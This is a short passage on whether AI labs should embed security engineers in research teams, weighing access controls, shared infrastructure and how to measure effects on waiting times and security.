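The findings from software companies may transfer only partly to AI labs. Early advice saves money on a product because developers may have to maintain a bad design for years. A researcher may run code once and discard it, so fixing every flaw would often waste time. Decisions about access deserve more attention because even a short experiment can expose model weights or let a model reach the internet.

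Many of those risks are also in shared systems. Many research workloads had access to OpenAI's package server, and an engineer embedded in one research team might have had no authority to change it. A central team can better secure such systems. Embedding looks most promising for the few teams whose work is unusually dangerous or hard for outsiders to understand, such as those testing models' hacking abilities.

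A lab could start with those teams and stagger the engineers' arrival. Approval services such as OpenAI's AccessManager presumably already record when a researcher requests access and when somebody grants it, so measuring changes in waiting times should take little work. Measuring security would take more, because testers would have to attack each team's systems before and after the engineer arrived.
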